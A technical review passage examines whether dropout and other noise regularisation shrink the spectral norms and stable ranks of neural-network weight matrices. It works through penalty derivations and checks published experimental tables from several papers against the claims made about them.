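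The experiment used MovieLens, which contains 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 people. Arora, Bartlett, Mianjy and Srebro compared dropout at rates of 0.1 to 0.4 with plain SGD. They also stopped SGD where its test error was lowest, which gave it an unfair advantage. The figures are root-mean-square test errors, except in the last column, which gives the theory's penalty strength, calculated from the width and the best dropout rate.

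| Width $h$ | SGD, end of training | SGD, best moment | Dropout, best rate | Best rate | $\lambda/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.1 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.3 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.774 | 0.3 | 0.0039 |
| 150 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.4 | 0.0044 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.772 | 0.4 | 0.0035 |

Dropout performed best at every width, and the best rate rose with width roughly as the theory requires. Between the narrowest and the widest model, $\lambda$ at the best rate grew sixfold, while $\lambda/h$ hardly changed. The match is only rough because there were four rates to choose from and the two widest models did best at the highest one.

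For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output, *Dropout* proves a similar bound. The load on a unit becomes its *flow*, the size of its outgoing weight times the root mean square of its activation. The sum of the flows is at most the square root of $h$ times the penalty, so a small penalty limits it. The ability of such networks to fit random signs is in turn at most

$$2A\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{rank}(C)}{\beta m}},$$

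where $A$ is the limit on the summed flows, $m$ is the number of training examples, and $\beta$ measures how much of the signal in any direction survives the ReLU (½ for symmetric inputs). In tests that distinguished fours from sevens in MNIST, a higher dropout rate gave a smaller generalisation gap at every width. The gap grew with width at a fixed rate, and the bound ranked the dropout rates in the right order.

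*Dropout* proves that a network can have a small penalty and arbitrarily large weights, because a unit is almost inactive when its inputs are almost perpendicular to its weight vector, however long that vector is. A network could therefore gain from dropout in the way the bound describes while its spectral norms stay large.

### The map and its layers

The shrinkage results all concern the product $W_2W_1$ (or its weighted form), whereas the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues use the norms of each layer. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by a nonzero constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant changes neither the map nor the dropout penalty, so the optimum does not determine the spectral norm of either layer.

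At the minimum, every unit's incoming and outgoing weights lie in the directions that the map uses, so each layer has the same rank as $W$. If dropout has reduced the map to rank one, both layers have a stable rank of exactly 1, however one rescales the units. At higher ranks, rescaling can change a layer's stable rank. When the two layers are balanced, the singular values of each are the square roots of those of $W$, so for $W$ = diag(3,1) each layer has a stable rank of 4/3. Tripling one unit's incoming weights in the equalised network, and dividing its outgoing weights by three, lowers the first layer's stable rank to 1.08 and raises its spectral norm from 1.73 to 4.31 without changing the penalty.

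## Whether noise penalises the spectral norms of a deep network's weights

The average loss over dropout masks rarely has a simple formula in a deep nonlinear network, so the exact calculation for linear networks does not apply. If the noise is small, a second-order expansion of the loss gives an approximate penalty. Nguyen and colleagues use this penalty to argue that noise leads training to weights with smaller spectral norms.

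### The penalty from small noise

Let $z$ be the activations of one hidden layer for a given input, $f(z)$ the outputs that the remaining layers compute from them, and $\ell$ the loss. Noise $\delta$ with mean zero and covariance matrix $C$ changes the loss by about

$$\ell(f(z+\delta)) - \ell(f(z)) \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top K\delta,$$

where $g$ and $K$ contain the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to $z$. The first term averages to zero, which leaves an average increase of $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(KC)$. By the chain rule,

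$$K = J^\top H J + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k}\nabla^2 f_k.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the outputs. The sum comes from the curvature of the network itself. It is zero for a linear network, and for a ReLU network except where a unit switches on or off. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) omits the sum for other networks too, because it can be negative and seems to matter less in practice.

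Dropout and multiplicative Gaussian noise perturb each activation in proportion to its size, so $C = \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(z)^2$, where $\lambda = (1-p)/p$ as before. The induced regulariser is then approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|A\|_F^2, \qquad A = H^{1/2} J\,\mathrm{diag}(z).$$

This penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian times the activations, with the outputs weighted by the curvature of the loss. For squared error, $H = 2I$ and the penalty is $\lambda\|J\,\mathrm{diag}(z)\|_F^2$. In a linear network with one hidden layer, this is the formula from the previous section, and it is exact because the loss is quadratic in the noise.

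If several layers receive independent noise, the expansion adds their penalties and leaves out the joint effect of noise in different layers, which can matter at ordinary dropout rates. In the earlier linear example, with two hidden layers of two units each and half the units dropped, the exact strength $\nu$ was 1.25, but the expansion gives only 1. The noise in each unit is also large at $p = 0.5$, where its standard deviation equals the size of the activation. The approximation can still be good if many units contribute to every output, because their errors partly average out.

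If the noise is instead additive and Gaussian, with variance $\eta^2$ at every activation whatever its size, the factor $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ disappears and the penalty is $\tfrac12\eta^2\|H^{1/2}J\|_F^2$. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the regulariser for this kind of noise and showed that it discourages functions with high-frequency components, i.e. those whose outputs vary rapidly with their inputs.

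In a ReLU network, larger hidden activations reduce the effect of additive noise in the hidden layers. Multiplying the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases by 10, and dividing the last layer's weights by 10, leaves the function unchanged. Every hidden activation becomes ten times larger, and the Jacobian from each hidden layer to the output becomes ten times smaller, so the noise penalty falls a hundredfold. The first layer's spectral norm grows tenfold. Unless weight decay or something else limits the weights, additive noise therefore favours a large spectral norm in the first layer.

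### The curvature of the loss

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If $\pi$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, then $H = \mathrm{diag}(\pi) - \pi\pi^\top$. The diagonal entry for class $k$ is $\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$, which is 0.25 when the class has probability ½ but about 0.01 when it has probability 0.99. As Wei and colleagues point out, dropout therefore penalises instability mainly in classes whose predicted probabilities are well away from 0 and 1.

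This weighting creates a problem for any argument that leads from the penalty to small weights. Consider a network that separates two classes with a single score $s$, to which 100 hidden units contribute equally. With half the units dropped, the variance of the score is $s^2/100$, and the penalty is

$$\frac{s^2}{200}\,\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The penalty is about 0.0014 at a score of 4 and about 0.0001 at a score of 8. Doubling the output weights doubles the output layer's spectral norm and quadruples the variance of the score, but divides the penalty by 13 because the prediction is now so confident that the noise hardly affects the loss. If the example is correctly classified, the ordinary training loss falls as well. The effect reverses for uncertain predictions, where raising the score from 1 to 2 more than doubles the penalty. The same penalty can therefore push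 a classifier's weights down on some examples and up on others.

### Explicit and implicit effects of dropout

Wei and colleagues call the induced regulariser the *explicit* effect of dropout, although Mianjy and colleagues called it an implicit bias. Training draws one random mask for each example at each step instead of using the average loss over masks, and the resulting noise in the gradient may affect which solution training reaches. Wei and colleagues call this the *implicit* effect.

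To separate the two, they averaged the loss over $k$ masks per example before each update. This leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the covariance of the dropout noise in the gradient by $k$. If only the explicit effect mattered, the result should not depend on $k$. Validation perplexity became markedly worse as $k$ rose in LSTM language models (an older recurrent design) trained on two small text datasets. It was still better at $k = 32$ than without dropout, so the explicit effect also helped.

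Averaging over masks might have harmed training in some other way, so Wei and colleagues then put the missing noise back. They computed the gradient under two further independent masks, took the difference, and added it to the update after multiplying it by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)}.$$

The difference has mean zero and twice the covariance of ordinary dropout noise, so this factor restores exactly the noise covariance that averaging removed. Performance then returned to the level of ordinary dropout.

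They also replaced dropout altogether with the second-order penalty and artificial gradient noise. The table gives their best validation perplexities on Penn Treebank, which has about 890,000 tokens. Without dropout, the best perplexity was around 120.

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.0 |
| Jacobian penalty with $H$ replaced by the identity, tuned | 108.8 |
| Second-order dropout penalty | 84.5 |
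| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Second-order dropout penalty and gradient noise | 73.0 |

The expansion therefore captures most of the explicit effect, even with 40% of the units dropped. But the second row is evidence against an explanation through spectral norms. Replacing $H$ with the identity penalises the unweighted size of the Jacobian times the activations, which is closer to a penalty on spectral norms than the weighted version, and it did hardly better than weight decay. Most of the benefit came from weighting the outputs by the model's uncertainty, which no summary of the weight matrices' singular values includes. A general reduction in sensitivity was therefore not enough to explain the improvement. Noise may still have changed the singular values, which Wei and colleagues did not measure.

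They also prove a generalisation bound for linear classifiers with cross-entropy loss. Every main term in the bound depends on both the loss's average first or second derivatives and a limit on the weights, so the bound can be good even with large weights if those derivatives are small enough. This gives a second way for noise to improve generalisation, which does not require a small spectral norm.

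The implicit effect is harder to connect to the spectrum. The gradient noise depends on the activations and on the loss's derivatives with respect to them. Some researchers have suggested, on heuristic grounds, that training drifts towards solutions where this noise is small. That would favour stability on the training data, but it does not specifically penalise the largest singular value of any layer.

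The importance of gradient noise also depends on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, a Transformer-XL model reached a perplexity of 29.45 without regularisation, 23.39 with ordinary dropout and 23.14 with four dropout masks per example, which reduce the gradient noise. Reducing the noise did not worsen perplexity, so the implicit effect had disappeared. The explicit penalty alone reached 24.12, which is most of dropout's improvement. With a fifth of the data, perplexity was worse with four masks (47.40) than with one (46.05).

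### From the penalty to smaller spectral norms

Nguyen and colleagues start from the same expansion for their correlated Gaussian dropout, which they call Variational Structured Dropout. It multiplies the activations of a layer by

$$\xi \sim \mathcal N\big(\mathbf 1,\; U\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha)\,U^\top\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The orthogonal matrix $U$ determines the directions of the noise and the numbers $\alpha_k$ its variance along each. Training adjusts both. To keep $U$ orthogonal, the method builds it from one to three reflections, each with its own learned axis.

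The method treats the noisy weights as a probability distribution, as PAC-Bayes proofs do, and trains it to fit the data while staying close to a prior. After the prior's variances have taken their best values, the divergence from the prior for a layer whose weight matrix has $Q$ outputs is

$$\frac{Q}{2}\sum_i \ln\frac{1+\sum_j \alpha_j U_{ij}^2}{\alpha_i}.$$

This expression penalises noise levels near zero. It does not contain the weights, so it does not shrink them. Any penalty on the weights must come from the noise's effect on the loss.

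For a deep linear network, the second-order expansion gives the penalty

$$\frac12\sum_k \alpha_k\, U_k^\top \Omega\, U_k, \qquad \Omega = A^\top A,$$

where $U_k$ is column $k$ of $U$ and $A$ is the weighted matrix $H^{1/2}J\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$ from above. (Nguyen and colleagues omit the factor ½. Their main text also has $\alpha_k^2$, but the derivation in their appendix correctly gives $\alpha_k$.) Each $U_k$ has length one, so $U_k^\top\Omega U_k$ is the squared amount by which $A$ stretches it. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the penalty favours solutions in which $A$ has a small spectral norm, "and thus of the network weights". They then cite the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues to connect this with generalisation.

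### Where the argument falls short

The first inference depends on what the rotation $U$ does. If all the noise variances equal the same number $\alpha$, the rotation cancels, because the columns of an orthogonal matrix form a complete set of perpendicular directions:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_k U_k^\top \Omega\, U_k = \frac{\alpha}{2}\operatorname{tr}\Omega = \frac{\alpha}{2}\|A\|_F^2.$$

This is the penalty for ordinary Gaussian dropout. With unequal variances, the penalty lies between the values that the smallest and the largest variance would give. Neither penalty singles out the direction that $A$ stretches most.

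Learning the rotation can even reduce how strongly the noise penalises the weights. Suppose two hidden units each contribute 2 to a single output, and the loss is half the squared error. Independent noise of variance 1 on each unit gives a penalty of $\tfrac12(4+4) = 4$. Now let the noise have variance 1.8 along the direction in which one activation rises as the other falls, and 0.2 along the direction in which both rise together. Each unit still has noise of variance 1, but the errors mostly cancel in the output, and the penalty falls to 0.8. The divergence from the prior rises by about 0.5, but it enters the objective only once for the whole data set, while the penalty falls by 3.2 on every training example. Training can therefore lower the penalty fivefold without changing the weights, by moving the noise into directions to which the network is insensitive.

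The Frobenius norm bounds the spectral norm from above, so a penalty close to zero forces $\|A\|_2$ close to zero. But the penalty can fall while the spectral norm rises. For example, going from diag(3,1,1) to diag(3.1,½,½) lowers the squared Frobenius norm from 11 to about 10.1 but raises the spectral norm from 3 to 3.1. The number of outputs limits how far the two norms can differ. With one output, $A$ has a single row for each input, so the norms are equal. With ten classes and cross-entropy, $A$ has rank at most 9, so for any given input, reducing the squared Frobenius norm by more than a factor of 9 also reduces the spectral norm.

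The inference in "and thus of the network weights" is a much larger step. In a linear network, $J$ is a product of weight matrices, and this product can be small even when its factors are large, as with diag(3,1) and diag(1,3) earlier. The factors' excess size in that example comes only from the scaling of the hidden units, to which dropout is insensitive. One could reply that the norms should be measured after balancing the units, so that each unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length.

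For a linear network with one hidden layer and isotropic inputs, this reply works to some extent. After balancing, each layer's squared Frobenius norm equals the sum of the loads $a_i$, and

$$\|W_1\|_2^2 \le \sum_{i=1}^h a_i \le \sqrt{h\sum_{i=1}^h a_i^2}.$$

The last sum is the dropout penalty divided by $\lambda$, so a small penalty limits the first layer's spectral norm, and the same holds for the second layer. But the limit is looser in wider networks. If $\sum_i a_i^2 = 1$, the spectral norm is at most about 3.2 with 100 hidden units and at most 10 with 10,000. With other inputs there may be no limit, because nearly inactive units add little to the penalty.

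Even with balanced units, the penalty can fall while every singular value stays the same. Suppose a network has three idle units and a ReLU unit with incoming weights $v$ and outgoing weights $u$. We can replace these with four identical ReLU units that have weights $v/2$ and $u/2$. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original output, so together they compute the same function. Independent noise on the four copies partly averages out, so together they add only a quarter as much to the penalty as the original unit did. Yet $W_1^\top W_1$ and $W_2W_2^\top$ have not changed, because $4 \times (v/2)(v/2)^\top = vv^\top$ and likewise for $u$. Both layers therefore have the same spectral norm, stable rank and effective rank as before. This seems the most direct objection to the argument, since it needs no unusual data and holds for any choice of scale.

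Nguyen and colleagues' derivation also assumes a linear network. Wei and colleagues obtained the penalty for nonlinear networks, but $J$ then varies with the input and is no longer a fixed product of the weight matrices. No step in the derivation explains why the stable rank should fall. Shrinking a matrix uniformly, for instance, would not change it. The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues is a reason to prefer a small stable rank at a given spectral norm, but it does not show that noise produces one. Nguyen and colleagues did measure lower stable ranks in the last layers of networks trained with their method, so these need another explanation. The nuclear-norm penalty is one candidate, though its proof covers only the whole map of a linear network with independent noise.

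### Hidden units that align

Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found that dropout tends to make the incoming weight vectors of hidden units line up in a few directions, an effect they call condensation. A condensed network is simpler than its width suggests, because units whose weight vectors point in the same direction detect the same feature. Condensation may occur because, as in the example of the split unit, dividing one unit's contribution to the output among several aligned units reduces the penalty.

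If condensation aligns all the incoming weight vectors with $m$ directions, the first layer's rank and stable rank are at most $m$, but its spectral norm may rise. For example, four units with perpendicular incoming vectors of length 1 give a spectral norm of 1 and a stable rank of 4. If the four vectors all point the same way, the spectral norm is 2 and the stable rank is 1. The Frobenius norm is 2 in both cases. At a fixed Frobenius norm, condensation should therefore raise the spectral norm as it lowers the stable rank, whereas Nguyen and colleagues expect both to shrink. Both could still fall if noise also made the weights much smaller.

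Mori and Mignacco found the opposite tendency, mentioned earlier, in which dropout weakens the correlation between hidden units. In their model, a two-layer "student" network learns from Gaussian inputs whose labels are the output of a fixed "teacher" network plus noise. The hidden units apply a smooth S-shaped function, and the student's output weights are fixed at one. Each student unit picks up part of the teacher's signal and a random component from the noise. Without dropout, all units train on the same examples and pick up similar random components, so their errors add up. With dropout, they often train on different examples, and their errors partly cancel in the output. Each unit aligns less well with the teacher because it gets fewer updates, but the network can still perform better overall.

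Their equations also determine the first layer's spectrum in some stages of training, although Mori and Mignacco do not calculate it. Starting from zero weights, the early cosine similarity between any two units' weight vectors equals the probability $p$ of keeping a unit. For $K$ student units this gives

$$\text{stable rank} \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)p}.$$

Early in training, dropout lowers the spectral norm but raises the stable rank. With four units, the stable rank is 1 without dropout and 1.6 with half the units dropped. After the same number of steps, the spectral norm is 44% smaller with dropout.

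The order reverses later in training, when dropout gives the larger spectral norm. At a small learning rate, the student reaches a plateau where all its units have the same weights, with or without dropout, so the stable rank is 1 in both cases. For two student and two teacher units, with each teacher unit's weight vector of length 1, the formula for the plateau gives a spectral norm of 0.82 without dropout and 1.18 with half the units dropped. The norm is larger with dropout because the active units must make up for the missing ones. Part of this difference is conventional, since the method multiplies the output weights by $p$ at test time.

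Without dropout, the plateau is unstable. Small differences between the units grow until each specialises in a different teacher unit, which brings the stable rank up to about 2 in this example. Mori and Mignacco show that strong enough dropout can prevent this when student and teacher have equally many units and the learning rate is small. The units then stay aligned, with a stable rank of 1. In this one model, dropout can raise the stable rank, leave it unchanged or hold it down, depending on when one measures it and how many units are dropped. The results assume every example is new, so they do not cover a network that memorises a fixed training set.

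### Random masks in the two passes

Training computes the network's outputs in a forward pass and the gradient in a backward pass. Ordinary dropout uses the same mask in both passes. Chizat and colleagues use this fact to divide the effect of dropout on a two-layer network into three parts.

- *Propagation noise* comes from the mask in the forward pass, which makes the outputs random.
- The *random metric* comes from the mask in the backward pass. Each step updates only some of the units, with steps larger by a factor of $1/p$.
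- The *penalty* comes from using the same mask in both passes. The mask factor of a unit then appears squared in its effect on itself, and the square averages $1/p$ instead of 1. The excess, $1/p - 1$, is the $\lambda$ of the induced regulariser.

Using independent dropout masks in the forward and backward passes removes the penalty and keeps the other two effects. Chizat and colleagues tried this with a ReLU network of 4,000 hidden units trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits. Masking only the backward pass gave almost the full benefit of dropout. Adding an independent mask in the forward pass did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

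The random metric has no obvious effect on the spectrum. Its average update equals the ordinary gradient step, so it adds no penalty on any norm. Chizat and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from letting some units take larger steps than the curvature of the loss would normally allow. Such steps might change the singular values, but the theory does not predict in which direction. If dropout in wide networks works mainly this way, the induced regulariser explains little of dropout's effect, regardless of how it changes spectral norms.

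Wei and colleagues' language-model experiments suggest otherwise for large data sets. Averaging over four masks makes the units' updates much less random, yet it did not hurt the Transformer-XL on the full WikiText-103 data. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns two layers and a simple task rather than a deep network trained on a lot of text. Given both results, we cannot assume that either the penalty or the random updates dominate everywhere.

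Noise and an explicit Jacobian penalty can also shape the gradient in different ways. In *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025) show that when data vary unusually strongly in one direction, the gradient for the first layer of a two-layer network is often close to a rank-two matrix. One part of this matrix follows the prediction errors, and the other follows the dominant direction in the data. Input noise can strengthen the first part, while a Jacobian penalty can strengthen the second. Repeated low-rank updates could lower the stable rank of the weights by building up a few directions, but such updates also occur without noise.

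### Fixed penalties in place of dropout

If dropout worked mainly through its induced regulariser, adding a suitable penalty to the loss could replace the random masks. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026), in *Explicit Dropout*, tried this for transformers. A transformer's attention layers compare "queries" with "keys" to decide how strongly each position should draw on the "values" at other positions. Feed-forward layers then process every position separately. For a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ with inputs $X$ and dropping probability $q$, their penalty is

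$$\frac{q^2}{2}\|XW^\top\|_F^2.$$

For the queries, the corresponding penalty is $\tfrac12 q^2\|XW_q^\top W_kX^\top\|_F^2$, which measures the size of the attention scores before scaling.

The derivation contains an error that changes what these penalties do. It averages the square of the part of the input that dropout removes. Two different entries of a row are both missing with probability $q^2$, but a single entry is missing with probability $q$, so the correct average is

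$$q^2X^\top X + q(1-q)\,\mathrm{diag}(X^\top X).$$

Agrawal and colleagues keep only the first term, which penalises large outputs. It arises because their masks do not scale up the surviving entries, so dropout reduces the average input. The omitted term reflects the randomness of the masks and corresponds to the usual dropout penalty. At their dropout rate of 0.2, its coefficient is 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the term they keep.

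On CIFAR-10, the best version of the penalty reached 86.4% test accuracy, compared with 85.5% for the best version with random masks. On CIFAR-100, random masks did better, at 59.1% compared with 56.8%. The comparisons do not include a network with neither dropout nor the penalty, so they do not show how much either approach helped. They are also weak evidence about whether dropout works through its average loss, because the penalty differs from the one dropout induces.

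Agrawal and colleagues did not measure singular values, so the following predictions come from the form of the penalties. With isotropic inputs, the feed-forward penalty is ordinary weight decay, which on its own does not change the stable rank. With other inputs, it penalises weights most along the directions in which the data vary most, so the stable rank could rise or fall. The query penalty depends on $W_q$ and $W_k$ only through the product $W_q^\top W_k$, so it does not determine the spectral norm of either.

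## Spectra measured in networks trained with and without noise

The theories in the last two sections predict different effects of dropout on the spectral norm. In a linear network with isotropic inputs, dropout should lower both the spectral norm and the stable rank of the whole map. If hidden units align, as Zhang and Xu observed, the stable rank should fall but the spectral norm may rise. Measurements on trained classifiers support the fall in stable rank but do not show a general fall in the spectral norm.

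### The last layers of four classifiers

Nguyen and colleagues measured the weight matrix of the last layer in four settings: a fully connected network on MNIST, LeNet (a small convolutional network) on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN. They trained each network in four ways. The baseline used weight decay and no noise. Monte Carlo dropout is ordinary dropout left on at test time, so the prediction is an average over many masks. Variational dropout multiplies activations by independent Gaussian noise and learns its variance. Structured dropout, their own method, uses correlated noise.

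*Supplement to "Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks"* reports the spectral norms and stable ranks below, and the test errors come from the main experiments. Each Frobenius norm is calculated by multiplying the spectral norm by the square root of the stable rank.

| Network and data | Training | Spectral norm | Stable rank | Frobenius norm | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
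| Fully connected, MNIST | Weight decay | 1.47 | 6.33 | 3.7 | 1.32 / 1.27 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.93 | 4.36 | 4.0 | 1.26 / 1.22 |
| | Variational dropout | 1.88 | 5.28 | 4.3 | 1.21 / 1.17 |
| | Structured dropout | 2.05 | 4.19 | 4.2 | 1.08 / 1.09 |
| LeNet, SVHN | Weight decay | 3.95 | 6.64 | 10.2 | 12.26 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 3.30 | 3.99 | 6.6 | 9.23 |
| | Variational dropout | 2.94 | 6.04 | 7.2 | 9.47 |
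| | Structured dropout | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.6 | 8.39 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 3.15 | 5.45 | 7.4 | 30.42 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 3.35 | 5.19 | 7.6 | 24.78 |
| | Variational dropout | 2.71 | 5.39 | 6.3 | 22.72 |
| | Structured dropout | 1.94 | 4.94 | 4.3 | 21.79 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | Weight decay | 1.62 | 6.78 | 4.2 | 12.44 |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.83 | 5.42 | 4.3 | 11.97 |
| | Variational dropout | 1.83 | 5.30 | 4.2 | 9.24 |
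| | Structured dropout | 1.36 | 5.23 | 3.1 | 8.38 |

The two MNIST errors are for networks with two and three hidden layers, and the supplement does not specify which network the spectra come from. The four methods rank in the same order for both networks.

Across three noise methods and four settings, the stable rank is lower with noise than in the baseline in all twelve comparisons, but the spectral norm is lower in only six. On MNIST, every noise method raises the spectral norm, and structured dropout raises it most, by 39%. Nguyen and colleagues describe their method, structured dropout, as giving "a consistent reduction in terms of both the spectral norm and stable rank". This is correct for the stable rank, which is lowest with structured dropout in every setting, but the method reduces the spectral norm in only three of the four settings.

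The Frobenius norms help explain the mixed result. For AlexNet on SVHN, the baseline, Monte Carlo dropout and variational dropout all have a Frobenius norm of about 4.2. Because this norm barely changes, a lower stable rank requires a higher spectral norm, which rises from 1.62 to 1.83. On MNIST, the noise methods also raise the Frobenius norm. On the other three tasks, structured dropout lowers the Frobenius norm enough to reduce both the spectral norm and the stable rank.

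These differences also affect the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. If the other layers and the margins stay the same, the bound's main term depends on the last layer through $s^2S + F^2$, where $s$ is the layer's spectral norm, $F$ its Frobenius norm and $S$ the summed stable ranks of the other layers. This quantity rises in the six comparisons where the spectral norm rises, despite the lower stable rank, and falls in the six where the spectral norm falls. Stable rank changes more consistently than the spectral norm, but its change never reverses the direction in which the bound moves.

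### Test error in the same networks

Noise reduced the test error in all twelve comparisons, including the six where the spectral norm rose. The clearest case is AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where Monte Carlo dropout raised accuracy from 69.58% to 75.22% and the spectral norm from 3.15 to 3.35. The standard deviations of these accuracies over five random seeds were 0.57 and 0.33 points, so the improvement was not chance. On SVHN, the AlexNets trained with Monte Carlo and variational dropout had the same spectral norm, but their errors were 11.97% and 9.24%. Dropout can evidently help without reducing the spectral norm of the last layer.

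At first, stable rank seems to be a much better proxy for test error than spectral norm. The four networks in each setting form six pairs, for a total of 24. The network with the lower stable rank has the lower test error in 22 pairs, but the network with the lower spectral norm has the lower test error in only 14.

However, most of those 22 successes carry little information. Twelve pairs compare noise with no noise, so any quantity that noise always lowers would predict them correctly. Another eight compare structured dropout with one of the other two noise methods, and structured dropout has both the lowest stable rank and the lowest error in every setting. The remaining four pairs compare Monte Carlo with variational dropout, and stable rank predicts the better network in two of them, which is no better than guessing.

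The supplement gives no error bars for the spectra, and some differences are small. For example, the stable rank of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 falls only from 5.45 to 5.39 with variational dropout. The twelve comparisons are also not independent, because all three noise methods in a setting share one baseline. If that baseline happened to have an unusually high stable rank, all three comparisons would show a fall.

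For Monte Carlo dropout, the supplement lists a separate penalty on the weights, whose strength Nguyen and colleagues tuned over seven values spanning a factor of a million. But the divergence term in structured dropout does not contain the weights. Part of the difference in spectral norm between the methods may therefore come from the weight penalties rather than the noise.

Finally, the table covers only the last layer of each network. With ten classes, this layer has ten outputs, so its stable rank cannot exceed 10 at any network width. Its scale is also partly arbitrary, because scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and another down can leave the network's function unchanged. The higher norm on MNIST might come with lower norms in earlier layers, but the published figures are not enough to check this.

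### Hidden layers in MiniAlexNet

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied hidden layers instead. They trained MiniAlexNet, a reduced AlexNet with two convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, on CIFAR-10. They tracked the weight matrices of the first two fully connected layers, which are 4,096 × 384 and 384 × 192. These matrices can have stable ranks far above 10, the limit for the last layer.

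Martin and Mahoney's method relies on a result about random matrices. If the entries of a large matrix are independent draws with the same variance, its singular values fill a band with a sharp upper edge. Before training, both matrices fit this pattern. During training, a few singular values move above the edge, and Martin and Mahoney interpret these outliers as structure learned from the data. The rest of the spectrum still looks random.

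The stable rank fell during training even without dropout or weight decay. In the first matrix, the squared spectral norm (the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$) grew from about 3 to about 4 on the paper's scale, so the spectral norm grew by about 15%. Most of the change happened in the first few epochs, and the stable rank levelled off when the training and test accuracies did.

With dropout, the stable rank and spectral entropy of both matrices fell further. The outlying singular values became much larger than without dropout, while the random-looking band narrowed. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (Martin and Mahoney, 2019), a shorter account of the work, attributes the extra fall in stable rank to the growth of these outliers.

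This lowers the stable rank in a different way from the linear theory. Take diag(3, 1, 1), which has a stable rank of 1.22. Subtracting 0.5 from every singular value, as in the linear theory, gives diag(2.5, 0.5, 0.5), which lowers the stable rank to 1.08 and the spectral norm to 2.5. A change like the one in MiniAlexNet might give diag(3.5, 0.9, 0.9), which lowers the stable rank to 1.13 but raises the spectral norm to 3.5. The stable rank alone therefore cannot distinguish the two changes, although they have opposite effects on the largest singular value.

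Dropout's scaling of the weights does not explain the increase. Martin and Mahoney used the Keras library, which scales up the surviving units during training, so the matrix needs no correction afterwards. Dropout may instead cause the increase by slowing the network's fit to its training images, though they did not test this. The training loss would then stay higher and keep producing large gradients, which could continue to strengthen the leading directions after an unregularised network has almost stopped learning.

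Weight decay also lowered the stable rank and enlarged the outliers in the same network, presumably through its interaction with the data, since the penalty alone would leave the stable rank unchanged. A low stable rank with a few large singular values is therefore not unique to dropout.

Martin and Mahoney then varied the batch size, the number of examples averaged for each gradient step, from 500 down to 2. Smaller batches make the gradient noisier, but they do not perturb the inputs, units or weights directly, as noisy regularisation does. The stable rank of both matrices fell steadily as the batches shrank, and test accuracy rose. Martin and Mahoney conclude that small batches regularise the network more strongly.

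The amount of training is a competing explanation. One pass through the data takes 250 times as many steps with batches of 2 as with batches of 500. With batches of 250 or more, the first matrix still looked random after training, and training accuracy also fell once batches grew beyond about 100. The networks trained with large batches may have learned less, in which case their high stable rank would be left over from the random starting weights rather than caused by lower noise.

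### The unembedding matrix of a language model

A language model's unembedding matrix is also a last layer, but it has tens of thousands of outputs, one for each possible token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares this matrix in two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream, the running state passed from layer to layer.

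The singular values were generally lower with dropout, and the difference was greatest for the ten or so smallest. Stolfo and colleagues had expected this because dropout, which can remove any coordinate of the internal state, encourages a model to store information redundantly. They reasoned that this redundancy would create linear dependencies in the unembedding matrix. Directions with tiny singular values have almost no direct effect on the scores.

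A near-zero singular value does not always indicate unused capacity. In several language models, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons whose output lies almost entirely in directions with near-zero singular values. These neurons hardly change the model's scores directly, but they increase the norm of the internal state, which the model rescales before computing the scores. This shrinks all the scores together and makes the model less confident.

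The comparison provides little evidence about stable rank. A proportional fall in all the singular values would not change it, and setting the ten smallest of the matrix's 768 singular values to zero would lower it by at most 1.3%, because they account for at most 10/768 of the squared Frobenius norm. Stolfo and colleagues compared a single pair of models and do not report the spectral norm or the stable rank.

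### Which changes in the weights are documented

Lower stable rank is the only change in the weights that recurs across the networks trained with noise. It appears in the last layers of four small image classifiers and in two hidden fully connected layers of a fifth. The spectral norm did not change consistently. It rose in MiniAlexNet's hidden layers and rose in some last layers but fell in others, while the singular values of Pythia's unembedding matrix mostly fell. The evidence therefore best supports the claim that noise lowers the stable rank of some weight matrices. This is narrower than Nguyen and colleagues' claim that noise shrinks the spectrum, and stable rank has less influence than the spectral norm on the bound they cite.

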